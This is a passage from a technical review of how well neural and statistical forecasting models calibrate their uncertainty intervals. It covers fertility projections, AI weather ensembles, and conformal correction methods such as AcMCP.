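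BayesTFR treated the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact. Liu and Raftery instead modelled the bias and error of each data source and started each simulated future from a different plausible past. Coverage rose to 79.6% and 94.5%. The average error of the central forecasts fell only slightly, from 0.250 to 0.242 births, so most of the improvement came from the intervals.

A network trained with quantile loss handles such errors less explicitly. Noisy rates in the training data make its forecast errors larger, so the loss pushes its quantiles further apart. The resulting width suits records of typical quality, but it adjusts to a particular country only if the network can recognise poor data from that country's recent history.

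### Coverage at low fertility

Over the fifteen years, NeuralTFR's central forecasts were about as accurate as BayesTFR's, and its interval scores were slightly better. The spline regression was similarly accurate, and these three models led the comparison.

The interval score slightly favours a network trained this way. For an 80% interval, the score equals ten times the sum of the quantile losses at the 10% and 90% levels, so the network was trained on essentially the quantity it was later tested on. But the score is proper, so a model with the correct distribution would still have had the best expected score.

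NeuralTFR and BayesTFR differed more in coverage than in their scores, especially at long horizons and low fertility. Among populations that started below 1.5 births per woman, NeuralTFR's 80% intervals contained 80.0% of outcomes in years 11 to 15. BayesTFR's coverage fell to about 63% in the group that started at moderately low fertility.

That figure is close to the 65% calculated above for a model that wrongly forecasts a recovery. The similarity doesn't prove that the cause is the same, since BayesTFR's intervals were too narrow in other tests because the data were uncertain. But measurement error is a less likely explanation in this group, because the populations with the poorest records tend to have high fertility.

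For the populations with fertility below 1.5, the spline's intervals contained only 61.8% of outcomes in years 11 to 15 before smoothing across years. A forecaster would normally smooth widths that vary erratically from one horizon to the next, as Chatfield recommends, so this result doesn't clearly favor the network. It does show that learning from outcomes at each horizon is not enough by itself. Few past cases of very low fertility have outcomes observed fifteen years later, and an interval that depends on a handful of them can easily be too narrow. A network that shares its parameters between all fifteen steps already does some smoothing across horizons.

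Ciganda and colleagues found that the network's forecasts follow a simple pattern. Fertility tends to rise slightly from the lowest levels and fall from higher ones, and recent trends affect the size of these changes more than their direction. The spline, a regression with one flexible curve, reproduces this pattern with similar accuracy, so the network's good coverage probably comes more from how it learned its interval widths than from any complicated dynamics that only a network could find.

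### Where the misses were

The misses were spread unevenly across populations. NeuralTFR's 95% intervals contained every observation in 57% of the 144 populations, but fewer than 80% of the observations in 6% of them (eight or nine populations).

With fifteen years from each of three origins, a population can have up to 45 outcomes. If misses were independent, correct 95% intervals would contain all 45 in only about 10% of populations, and almost no population would have coverage below 80%. If instead the fifteen outcomes from each origin were always all inside or all outside their intervals, all 45 would be inside in 86% of populations, and the other 14% would have coverage of two-thirds or less. The actual figures lie between these two extremes. They are consistent with intervals that are calibrated on average but miss in long runs, so a planner in an affected country would see the forecast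 fail year after year.

Some of these failures had a common cause. From 2006, NeuralTFR, the spline and BayesTFR all wrongly forecast rising fertility in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea. The forecasts followed the historical pattern of slight rises from the lowest levels, which these populations did not repeat. In Uzbekistan and Mongolia, all three models forecast declines, but fertility rose.

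Agreement between the three models was therefore no evidence that they were right. They differ greatly in form but all drew on much the same fertility record. The spread of NeuralTFR's ten refits could not have reliably revealed the problem either.

Ciganda and colleagues caution that the forecast periods overlap and that the populations are not independent. In *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, Fosdick and Raftery (2012) measured the dependence between countries for BayesTFR. Among countries with fewer than 3 births per woman, forecast errors had an average correlation of 0.37 for pairs in the same region and 0.09 for other pairs. If the 144 populations were spread evenly over the UN's 22 regions and had these correlations, their outcomes in any one year would provide roughly as much information as 65 independent ones. The group below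 1.5 births per woman is smaller, so its coverage of exactly 80.0% is partly luck.

The same correlations matter when combining national forecasts. Fosdick and Raftery found that BayesTFR's 80% intervals for whole regions contained only 68% of outcomes between 1990 and 2010, although its intervals for single countries had about the right coverage. The model had simulated each country independently, so national errors cancelled in its regional averages, when in reality they pointed the same way. They corrected this by drawing correlated innovations for countries that share a border, a region or a former colonial power, which left the national intervals unchanged. The same correction can't be applied to NeuralTFR's intervals, because there are no simulated paths to link.

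### The first version's wider intervals

The results above come from the paper's second version, from November 2026. The first version, from May, had a different design and test. Ciganda and colleagues trained that version's network with scheduled sampling on data up to 2008, and tested it on 2009 to 2023 in 192 countries and territories. Its widest interval had a nominal level of 90% instead of 95%.

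They also smoothed the most erratic series, which made all the forecasts look better. The table shows the averages with and without this step.

| Measure | NeuralTFR, smoothed | BayesTFR, smoothed | NeuralTFR, unsmoothed | BayesTFR, unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% | 84.2% |
| Interval score | 1.228 | 1.305 | 1.475 | 1.509 |
| CRPS | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.162 |

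The smoothing averaged each value with earlier and later ones. Smoothed outcomes are easier to predict, and if the smoothing ran across the end of 2008, information about the test period could also have leaked into the training data. The unsmoothed results are therefore more reliable. The network still performs better on them, but by a smaller margin, and its intervals become slightly too narrow.

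Ciganda and colleagues described the first network's intervals as too wide in many countries, where coverage was above 90%. BayesTFR's intervals were typically narrower, though in a few countries they were extremely wide. Since the network's average coverage was almost exactly 90%, the countries with too much coverage must have offset others with too little. In South Korea, for instance, the network forecast a smaller decline than occurred, and in Kazakhstan and Romania it forecast further decline even though the trend had already reversed.

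However, coverage above 90% in a single country is weak evidence that its intervals are too wide. Each country has only fifteen outcomes, so 14 hits give 93% coverage. Even if the outcomes were independent and each interval had exactly a 90% chance of containing its outcome, 55% of countries would have coverage above 90%.

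## Do the ensembles of AI weather models spread as fast as their errors grow?

NeuralTFR takes fifteen recursive steps, and its test used three forecast origins. A neural weather model takes 30 to 60 steps to forecast fifteen days, each advancing the whole atmosphere by 6 or 12 hours. Its forecasts can be checked every day at about a million points on a global grid. Neighbouring points and overlapping forecasts share errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes would, but still far more than is available for fertility. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so an ensemble that spreads at the wrong rate soon becomes miscalibrated.

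Ensembles from the best recent models spread about as fast as their errors grow for most variables at single locations. Ensembles from earlier neural models spread too slowly, largely because developers trained those models to minimise squared error.

### Spread, error and rank

Meteorologists compare the standard deviation of the runs, called the spread, with the typical error of the runs' mean. Suppose that M runs and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The outcome varies around the distribution's centre with variance σ², and the mean of the runs does so with variance σ²/M. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

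σ² + σ²/M = σ²(M + 1)/M

The variance among the runs is σ² on average. The spread-skill ratio corrects for the difference:

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean

The correction is 1% for an ensemble of 50 runs and 22% for an ensemble of two. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) uses this correction. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) instead subtracts the sampling variance of the ensemble mean from its squared error. Both versions of the ratio should be close to 1 for a calibrated ensemble.

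A ratio below 1 usually means overconfidence. If the errors are normal and unbiased, 80% intervals contain 75% of outcomes at a ratio of 0.9, 63% at 0.7 and 42% at 0.43. A bias also lowers the ratio, because it adds to the error but not to the spread.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose the correct spread is 1 on calm days and 2 on stormy days, but an ensemble has a spread of 2 on calm days and 1 on stormy days. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the overall ratio is 1, but the 80% intervals contain 99% of outcomes on calm days and 48% on stormy days. Grouping the forecasts by their spread would reveal the fault.

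A rank histogram gives more detail. The forecaster sorts the runs from lowest to highest and records where the outcome falls among them. With 50 runs there are 51 possible places, and about 2% of outcomes should fall in each if the ensemble is calibrated. As with the transform histogram, a U shape indicates too little spread, a hump indicates too much, and a slope indicates bias.

These tests usually compare forecasts with analyses, which are estimates of the atmosphere's state that combine observations with a short forecast. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) points out that testing against a single analysis favours ensembles with too little spread at short horizons. At the forecast origin, an ensemble would get the best score by starting every run from the analysis, as if that state were known exactly.

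### How forecasters make the runs differ

Physics-based ensembles start from perturbed states. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) builds an ensemble with its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF repeats its analysis with perturbed observations and a perturbed model to get a set of plausible present states. It then adds the kinds of perturbation that grow fastest, and randomly changes the model during each run.

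A deterministic neural network can also produce an ensemble if it is run from perturbed starting states. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, an earlier network from Google DeepMind. They had to add extra noise to the starting states to increase the spread, but the ensemble was still consistently overconfident.

*A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) used lagged ensembles, which combine forecasts started at different times but valid at the same moment, so it did not need to choose perturbations. Lagged ensembles of some neural models of that period also had too little spread. Other early ensembles combined separately trained networks, and Lang and colleagues report that these tended to have too little spread as well.

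Newer models add random noise at every step, so each run is a sample path. Many also perturb the starting states, and one uses separately trained networks as well.

### Why squared error shrinks the spread

Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 20 units at either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecast of the full storm at A has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 20² + 20² = 800 if it is wrong. Its average error is therefore 400. A blurred forecast, with a 10-unit drop at both towns, always has a total squared error of 10² + 10² = 200. Training on squared error therefore favours the blurred forecast, even though the pressure will not drop by 10 units at both towns.

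A storm's position is only slightly uncertain six hours ahead, so training a network on one six-hour step causes little blurring. But developers often train a network on several consecutive steps of its own forecast to improve its accuracy. GraphCast's training covered forecasts up to three days ahead. Training further ahead causes more blurring because the best forecast has to average more possible futures.

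Averaging also makes the forecast less sensitive to its starting state. If a wave's future phase is normally distributed with a standard deviation of s radians, the average of the possible waves has e^(−s²/2) times the height of a real one. This is 61% for s = 1, about a sixth of a cycle, and 14% for s = 2. A small shift in the starting phase has less effect on the average than on a real wave, by the same factor, so runs that start from different states stay too close together.

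*A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* found that training models on several forecast steps worsened the calibration of their ensembles. GraphCast had better single forecasts than Pangu-Weather, another early network, but their lagged ensembles performed about equally well.

### The missing butterfly effect

Tiny errors in a forecast's starting state grow very fast in storm clouds, then spread to larger scales, and affect even planetary weather patterns after about two weeks. Researchers call this the butterfly effect. It goes beyond ordinary chaos because smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement in measuring the starting state extends the forecast by less than the one before.

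Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the rapid early growth of tiny errors. When the starting perturbations were as large as current measurement uncertainty, their growth mostly matched that in a physics-based model. When the perturbations were tiny, Pangu-Weather completely failed to reproduce the rapid early growth. If its behaviour were realistic, better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

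The perturbations in the tiny case were 0.1% of the usual size, so their variance was a million times smaller. The variance of large errors roughly doubles each day, and at that rate the tiny errors would take 20 days to reach the usual starting size. In the most detailed physics-based simulation, their variance grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, which removed most of the difference.

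Selz and Craig repeated the experiment with six AI models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast early growth. The other four showed some, but it came from numerical noise. In two of them, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

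After about 48 hours, errors grew at similar rates in all the models, including the physics-based one. Selz and Craig saw no sign that the missing effect harms current forecasts, which start with much larger errors. The effect might matter in rare situations, such as severe thunderstorms over a continent. The experiment therefore shows that the models have a physical defect, but not that their ensembles have the wrong spread.

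Selz and Craig suspect errors in the training data, because the errors in analyses are much larger than the tiny perturbations. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause is missing detail in the data instead. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data without measurement errors, from a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Those trained on every variable at every time step showed something like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. All the networks were trained to minimise squared error, so that can't be the main cause of the missing effect.

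Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps had slow error growth and made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with fast growth and only 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps. But the one-hour version needs 24 times as many passes, so accumulated errors may explain part of its lower accuracy. At the smallest scales, its runs also spread further apart than is physically possible.

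### Models trained to produce distributions

GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, turns random noise into a realistic state of the atmosphere by refining it in several passes. For each 12-hour step, it starts from new noise and uses the two preceding states as inputs. Price and colleagues trained it only on single steps, then ran it recursively for 30 steps from perturbed starting states. In a test on 2019 with an ensemble of 50 runs, its spread-skill ratio was usually close to 1, and its rank histograms tended to be flat. Its CRPS, the score for whole distributions, was significantly better than that of ECMWF's ensemble for 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and horizon.

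Other developers train directly on the CRPS. In the storm example, a model that puts the full storm at A in half its runs and at B in the other half has a CRPS of 5 at each town, compared with 10 for the blurred forecast. Training on several steps therefore doesn't have to blur the runs if the right distribution gets the best score.

Training usually generates only a few runs at a time, which can bias the spread. The usual CRPS formula also pairs each run with itself, so with two runs, half the pairs have a distance of zero. If the outcomes are normally distributed, a network would then get its best score with only 38% of the correct spread. The "fair" CRPS removes this bias by leaving out these pairs.

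Under the fair CRPS, however, if one of two runs exactly equals the outcome, the other can take any value without changing the score. To avoid this weakness, Lang and colleagues trained AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's neural ensemble model, on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. By the same calculation, the spread that scores best under this mixture is about 5% too small when training uses two runs.

AIFS-CRPS injects noise at each 6-hour step and is trained on forecasts of up to 12 steps. A tag in its input shows whether a step starts from an analysis, as the first does, or from the model's own output. The research on exposure bias examined this kind of tag. In medium-range forecasts, AIFS-CRPS outperformed the IFS ensemble for most variables and horizons. After ten days its runs still contained realistic detail, whereas a version trained on squared error had lost much of it.

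*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, another Google DeepMind model, which combines four separately trained networks with noise. Each run uses one network throughout. At every 6-hour step, 32 new random numbers perturb the network's parameters. The same numbers apply everywhere on the globe, which encourages a coherent weather pattern.

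In a 56-run test on 2023 data, FGN's spread-skill ratio was very close to 1 at all horizons up to 15 days. GenCast was slightly less well calibrated for the first five to seven days. FGN's CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's on average. During development, one training seed produced several unstable forecasts, so Alet and colleagues replaced that network.

NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 uses noise that is correlated across space and time. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (*FourCastNet 3*, 2025) tested it on data from 2020 with 50 runs. The spread was slightly too large for up to 24 hours, then too small, before gradually approaching the right size.

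These models also reproduce much of the spread of a physics-based ensemble. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble. At scales of about 4,000 kilometres and above, three began with less spread than the IFS ensemble, caught up after about 12 hours and then spread at the same rate. The fourth, GenCast, had similar spread to the IFS ensemble from the first step. At about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM's variance was initially less than a tenth of the IFS ensemble's and never caught up. The comparison covers one starting date and does not measure forecast errors.

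Adding noise during training can also help a model continue from its own output. Glawion, Polz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resolution*, tested this on a network that adds regional detail to a global climate simulation. When they trained it on exact previous states, it diverged once it had to use its own predictions. When they added noise to those states, it ran in hourly steps for up to six months, and its spread shrank only slightly in the first 24 hours. This task is easier than weather forecasting because the global simulation gives the network new information every hour.

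### Where the spread is still wrong

Three tests show how much the match between spread growth and error growth depends on the quantity being forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) examined a model that also estimates its own starting state. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) made ensembles by randomly changing the parameters of four deterministic networks. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) forecast radar measurements of storms over short periods.

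| Ensemble and quantity | Horizon | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model, six variables | Forecast origin | 0.43 to 0.68 |
| End-to-end model, six variables | 1 day | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| End-to-end model, temperature near the ground | Average over days 1 to 10 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end model, five other variables | Average over days 1 to 10 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Perturbed parameters, single grid points | 5 days | 0.83 to 0.98 |
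| Perturbed parameters, single grid points | 10 days | 0.94 to 1.11 |
| Perturbed parameters, average over the map | 10 days | 0.66 to 3.2 |
| Three models trained to produce distributions, average over the map | 10 days | 0.62 to 1.42 |
| Radar forecasts | All horizons tested | About 0.43 |

The end-to-end model was overconfident about its starting state but close to calibrated a day later. Its rank histograms were also nearly flat. The two outermost ranks together held 4.6% to 5.2% of outcomes at day 10, compared with 4% for a calibrated ensemble.

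The radar ensemble's spread grew steadily with the horizon, but it was always less than half the size of the errors.

The perturbed networks had nearly the right spread at single grid points, but three of the four had far too much spread in the average over the map, because each run was too high or too low by a similar amount everywhere. Suppose this shared offset accounts for 10% of the variance between runs but only 1% of the variance of the real errors. The ratio of spread to error can then be 1 at every grid point but √10, or about 3.2, for the map average, where the local differences cancel. A forecaster who needs a national or global average should therefore test the spread of that average directly.

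*WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that the ensemble from Google DeepMind's newest model generally spread too little for tropical cyclone intensity. It also spread too little for the extent of 34-knot and 50-knot winds, and this shortfall was generally larger than in the previous version. For storm position, calibration was slightly worse than the previous version's at short horizons and slightly better at long ones.

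### Record-breaking heat

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts of temperature over land in 2022 from the physics-based IFS ensemble with those from WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, the operational versions of GenCast and FGN. The IFS ensemble had a larger calibration error than either AI model. Its spread-skill ratio was 0.65 to 0.7 at short horizons and rose to about 0.88 at five days, and actual temperatures were above all its forecasts far more often than below them all. Both AI models were well calibrated overall, though WeatherGen had slightly too little spread when it predicted high uncertainty.

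A record in this study is a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and time of day. The table gives the number of records that occurred divided by the number expected from the three-day forecast probabilities, and the share of records that were higher than every run. The last column gives a range across horizons. The last row is the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical adjustment.

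| Ensemble | Actual records divided by forecast records | Records above every run |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9% to 17% |
| WeatherGen | About 0.95 | 11% to 21% |
| IFS | 1.48 | 39% to 45% |
| IFS, adjusted | 0.72 | 9% to 16% |

The adjusted IFS missed as few records as the AI models, but its probabilities implied 39% more records than occurred. WeatherNext 2 also missed few records, but it forecast about as many as occurred.

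Even a calibrated ensemble of 50 runs will lie entirely below more than 2% of heat records, because selecting records also selects cases that turned out hotter than forecast. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed, records lie at least 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the forecast explains 90% of the variance. A calibrated ensemble would then lie entirely below about 10% of records, or about 20% if the forecast explained only 75% of the variance. The AI models' figures are therefore compatible with good calibration.

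The study covers only one year, 2022, which Alet and colleagues had already used to evaluate FGN during its development, so it is not a completely fresh test of WeatherNext 2. *Beyond the record* (2026) also found that AI ensembles outperformed leading physics-based systems when conditions exceeded local historical records, for most of the variables and horizons it examined.

Zhang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion earlier in 2026, but mainly from single forecasts rather than ensembles. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of them. Zhang and colleagues also judged forecasts on days when a record was set. Adding three degrees to every forecast would improve the results on those days and worsen them on most others.

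*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking of forecasts depended strongly on how the score weighted misses against false alarms. The single forecasts contained similar amounts of information, and most of the differences came from miscalibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated such forecasts before comparing them and found that the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

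## Can miscalibrated intervals be corrected?

Forecasters can partly correct miscalibrated intervals. If they know how wrong past intervals were, they can widen, narrow or shift new ones without changing the model, as in the statistical adjustment of the IFS ensemble. Such corrections usually bring average coverage closer to the nominal level, but they do much less to fix errors that differ between horizons or situations.

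### Intervals from past errors

The simplest correction replaces the model's intervals with intervals built from past forecast errors. The forecaster makes forecasts from past origins, records the outcome minus the forecast at each horizon, and adds the quantiles of these errors to the new forecast for that horizon. Like predictive residuals, the errors come from outcomes outside the training data.

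Suppose that 20 past forecasts at some horizon had these errors, in order of size:

−9, −7, −6, −4, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14

For an 80% interval, the forecaster takes the second lowest and second highest past errors, −7 and 11. If the new forecast is 60, the interval runs from 53 to 71. It extends further above the forecast than below because past forecasts were too low by 1.35 on average, so the method corrects bias as well as width. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 21 errors, the earlier formula for ensemble runs gives a probability of 17/21, or 81%, that the interval contains the outcome.

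As in tests of coverage, long horizons leave few independent errors. Twenty errors from successive origins, each 15 steps ahead, cover only 34 steps, and at most two of them don't overlap. Twenty non-overlapping errors would require 300 steps of held-out data, or 300 years for an annual series.

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, tested the method on simulated series of 120 observations. They fitted each forecasting model to 30 observations at a time, which gave 90 past errors one step ahead and 81 ten steps ahead, though only nine of the 81 don't overlap. The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals built from these errors and of 80% intervals calculated with the model's own formula. The AR(1) series has a slope of 0.85.

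| Series and forecasting model | Formula, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Past errors, 1 step | Past errors, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), correct model | 78.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 73.0% |
| AR(1), forecast as a random walk | 79.6% | 91.6% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| Random walk, forecast as an AR(1) | 78.3% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 71.2% |
| AR(1), every forecast too high by one innovation standard deviation | 59.5% | 68.7% | 78.2% | 74.1% |

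Using past forecast errors to correct the intervals offers no advantage when the model is correct. It helps most when the model is biased or has the wrong persistence, although coverage still falls as the horizon grows.

The method works in the long run if the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and the forecaster fits the model to a window of fixed length. If the window grows, the early errors come from models with less training data and don't represent the current model's errors. Even when both conditions are met, the interval has the same width in calm and turbulent periods.

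### Relabelling the quantiles

Relabelling keeps the model's quantiles but changes which of them form the interval. To get a 90% interval, the forecaster uses the quantiles that 5% and 95% of past outcomes fell below, whatever their nominal levels. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, the study of 14 models, Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds contained 77% of later outcomes. Relabelling with earlier data moved the endpoints to the model's 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles, which raised coverage to 91%.

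Isotonic recalibration learns such a correction for every level at once by fitting a non-decreasing map from nominal levels to observed frequencies. It takes almost no computation, but it is unreliable outside the range of levels it was fitted to. When the researchers fitted the map to quantiles from 10% to 90% and applied it to the 1% quantile, the error was 10.3 points, compared with 7.7 without correction.

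The usual map is the same for all horizons, which limits what it can correct. In an earlier example, 95% of outcomes fell below the 90% quantile one step ahead and 85% two steps ahead. The pooled error is zero, and the horizon-wise error and the horizon gap are both 5 points. If the forecaster switches to a higher quantile, neither share falls, so the one-step share is still at least 5 points too high. A lower quantile leaves the two-step share at least 5 points too low. Either way, the average error across the two horizons is at least 2.5 points, half the gap.

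The study proves that, for any number of horizons, no single map can bring the horizon-wise error below half the original horizon gap. For each quantile level, the proof computes two sums: the excesses at horizons where too many outcomes fall below the quantile, and the shortfalls at the other horizons. The gap is twice the smaller sum, divided by the number of horizons and averaged over the levels. Any single shift leaves at least one of the sums as large as before.

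Corrections will rarely get close to this limit. In the example, the error falls to 2.5 points only if the second share rises to 90% while the first stays at 95%, which can happen only if no one-step outcomes lie between the old quantile and the new one. If both shares move by the same amount, the average error stays at 5 points until the share at one horizon is exactly right, and then grows. A separate map for each horizon would avoid the problem but leave fewer past outcomes for fitting each map. The study leaves such maps to future work.

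Isotonic maps were fitted to the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested on the later ones in 42 dataset configurations. On average, they reduced the pooled error by 37% and the horizon-wise error by 19%, but increased the horizon gap by 24%.

The gap between the pooled and horizon-wise errors can grow even when the forecasts improve. Suppose the shares below a quantile are 4 points too low at one horizon and 10 points too low at another. The pooled and horizon-wise errors are both 7 points, so the gap is zero. After an upward shift of 7 points, one share is 3 points too high and the other is 3 points too low. The horizon-wise error falls to 3 points, but the pooled error falls to zero because the two errors cancel, so the gap grows to 3 points.

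Relabelling reduced horizon-wise error in only 62% of the combinations of model and dataset. The average reduction was 39% for Sundial, whose intervals were too narrow at every horizon, but less than 1% for Moirai-Large. For Moirai-Small's hourly traffic forecasts, whose errors follow the time of day, it raised the horizon-wise error from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Relabelling hardly changed the errors that differ between high and low predictions, such as those in the pollution forecasts.

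When the researchers instead fitted the maps to a random 20% of forecasts, the pooled error fell by 67%. A random sample includes forecasts from throughout the test period, which a real forecaster doesn't have. The difference suggests that a map learned from the past soon becomes less accurate.

### Conformal prediction and feedback from misses

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn past errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage. The basic version assumes that the past errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The 17/21 in the first example depends on this assumption. When it holds, the coverage guarantee applies even if the model is poor, and whatever the distribution of the errors, though a poor model will have wide intervals.

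Errors from a single time series are rarely exchangeable, because large errors tend to cluster and a fitted model becomes outdated. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) notes that the basic method therefore has no guarantee for most time-series forecasts.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a version in 2021 that doesn't need exchangeability. In adaptive conformal inference, the forecaster keeps a working miss rate, a, and issues an interval with nominal level 1 − a. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the rate:

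new a = old a + γ(α − m)

Here α is the target miss rate, m is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. For 80% intervals and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4 percentage points and a hit raises it by 1. A miss therefore widens the next interval, and four hits cancel the change. The working rate can stay near one level only if about four hits occur for every miss, which is 80% coverage.

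If the misses continue, the working rate reaches zero and the interval becomes infinite, so the next outcome must be a hit. The guarantee therefore holds for any sequence of outcomes. If the working rate starts at 20%, the share of misses after T outcomes differs from 20% by at most

(0.8 + γ)/(γT)

After 1,000 outcomes, this is 1.7 percentage points for γ = 0.05 but 16 points for γ = 0.005, a common choice.

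Li and Rodríguez (2025), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, explain that without exchangeability, only infinite intervals can guarantee coverage at every moment, so a useful method can guarantee at most long-run coverage. They also note that updating each nominal level separately can produce an 80% interval that extends beyond the 95% interval. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rejects epidemic forecasts with this fault. In their experiments, the share of forecasts without it was as low as 0% for some methods.

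### Delayed feedback and AcMCP

The outcome of a forecast made h steps ahead is not known until h steps later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version in which each outcome changes the interval h steps later. The updates therefore form h interleaved sequences. For a horizon of five steps, the result at time 1 changes the interval for time 6, whose result changes the interval for time 11. The results at times 2 to 5 affect neither interval, so each sequence is corrected only once every five steps.

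How much the delay matters depends on how long errors stay related. A ten-step delay is long if errors become unrelated after three steps, but short if they stay related for fifty. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio of the delay to how long errors stayed related strongly predicted performance when the errors followed an AR(1) process, but less strongly when their volatility changed.

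Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, propose a more elaborate method called AcMCP (autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction). It adjusts a separate upper and lower margin for each horizon. For 90% intervals, the target miss rate is 5% on each side. The upper margin comes from four steps:

1. Record the errors of past forecasts whose outcomes have arrived. For horizon h, the newest of these forecasts is h steps old.
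2. Raise the margin if the latest outcome was above its interval, and otherwise lower it. The rise is 19 times as large as the fall.
3. Add a correction based on all misses so far. It is small while their number is close to the target and grows without limit as the excess accumulates.
4. Add a prediction of the coming error.

The lower margin works the same way with the signs reversed, and the two margins around the forecast form the interval.

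The fourth step is meant to use the dependence between errors at different horizons. Wang and Hyndman derive an approximation for this dependence that also covers nonlinear models. AcMCP averages two predictions of the h-step error. One comes from a moving-average model of past h-step errors, which allows for the innovations that errors fewer than h steps apart share. The other comes from a regression of the h-step error on the errors at shorter horizons from the same origin. Those shorter-horizon errors haven't occurred yet, so the regression uses predictions of them.

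This step can add only limited information. A moving-average model with a memory of h − 1 steps predicts the average error at h steps ahead, and the regression starts from similar predictions. The step should therefore mostly correct a lasting bias rather than predict individual errors. In Wang and Hyndman's simplest test, the intervals with and without the step mostly overlapped.

The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on these predictions. After n outcomes at horizon h, coverage is at least the nominal level minus

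2(c·g(n) + h)/n

The term c·g(n) depends on how strongly the third step reacts, and it grows more slowly than n. The h accounts for forecasts issued before the margins widen. For forecasts 12 steps ahead, this delay alone allows a shortfall of 16 percentage points after 150 outcomes and 1 point after 2,400. Hallberg Szabadváry's bound has no such term, although forecasts already issued can cause extra misses in his method too.

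Wang and Hyndman tested 90% intervals on two simulated series and on real data from Victoria, Australia, for daily electricity demand and monthly spending on eating out. AcMCP's coverage over rolling windows generally stayed closer to 90% than that of the standard conformal methods. For electricity demand, its intervals were 19% narrower three days ahead and 22% narrower seven days ahead than those from a version that predicts each horizon's errors separately.

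One of the simulated series followed a fixed linear rule, so the correct width can be calculated. Three steps ahead, AcMCP's intervals had 90.0% coverage but an average width of 4.86, compared with the correct width of 4.24. The extra 15% probably comes mainly from continually adjusting the intervals, which makes them too wide at some times and too narrow at others.

Wang and Hyndman also compared AcMCP with a multi-step version of adaptive conformal inference. They tuned the latter's step size on the test data, which gave it an advantage it would not have in real forecasting. The table shows the results for spending on eating out, with interval widths in millions of dollars.

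| Months ahead | Coverage: adaptive | Coverage: AcMCP | Lowest coverage in any window: adaptive | Lowest coverage in any window: AcMCP | Average width: adaptive | Average width: AcMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 89% | 90% | 83% | 67 | 66 |
| 7 | 89% | 87% | 78% | 73% | 141 | 187 |
| 9 | 86% | 90% | 68% | 87% | 156 | 194 |
| 11 | 86% | 89% | 70% | 85% | 164 | 234 |

At 9 and 11 months, AcMCP avoided the worst periods, but its intervals were 24% and 43% wider, respectively. At 7 months, its intervals were 33% wider and still contained fewer outcomes. The adaptive method's interval widths depend partly on a cap. Across the four series, between 12% and 89% of its intervals would have had an infinite endpoint, which Wang and Hyndman replaced with a finite value based on the largest past error.

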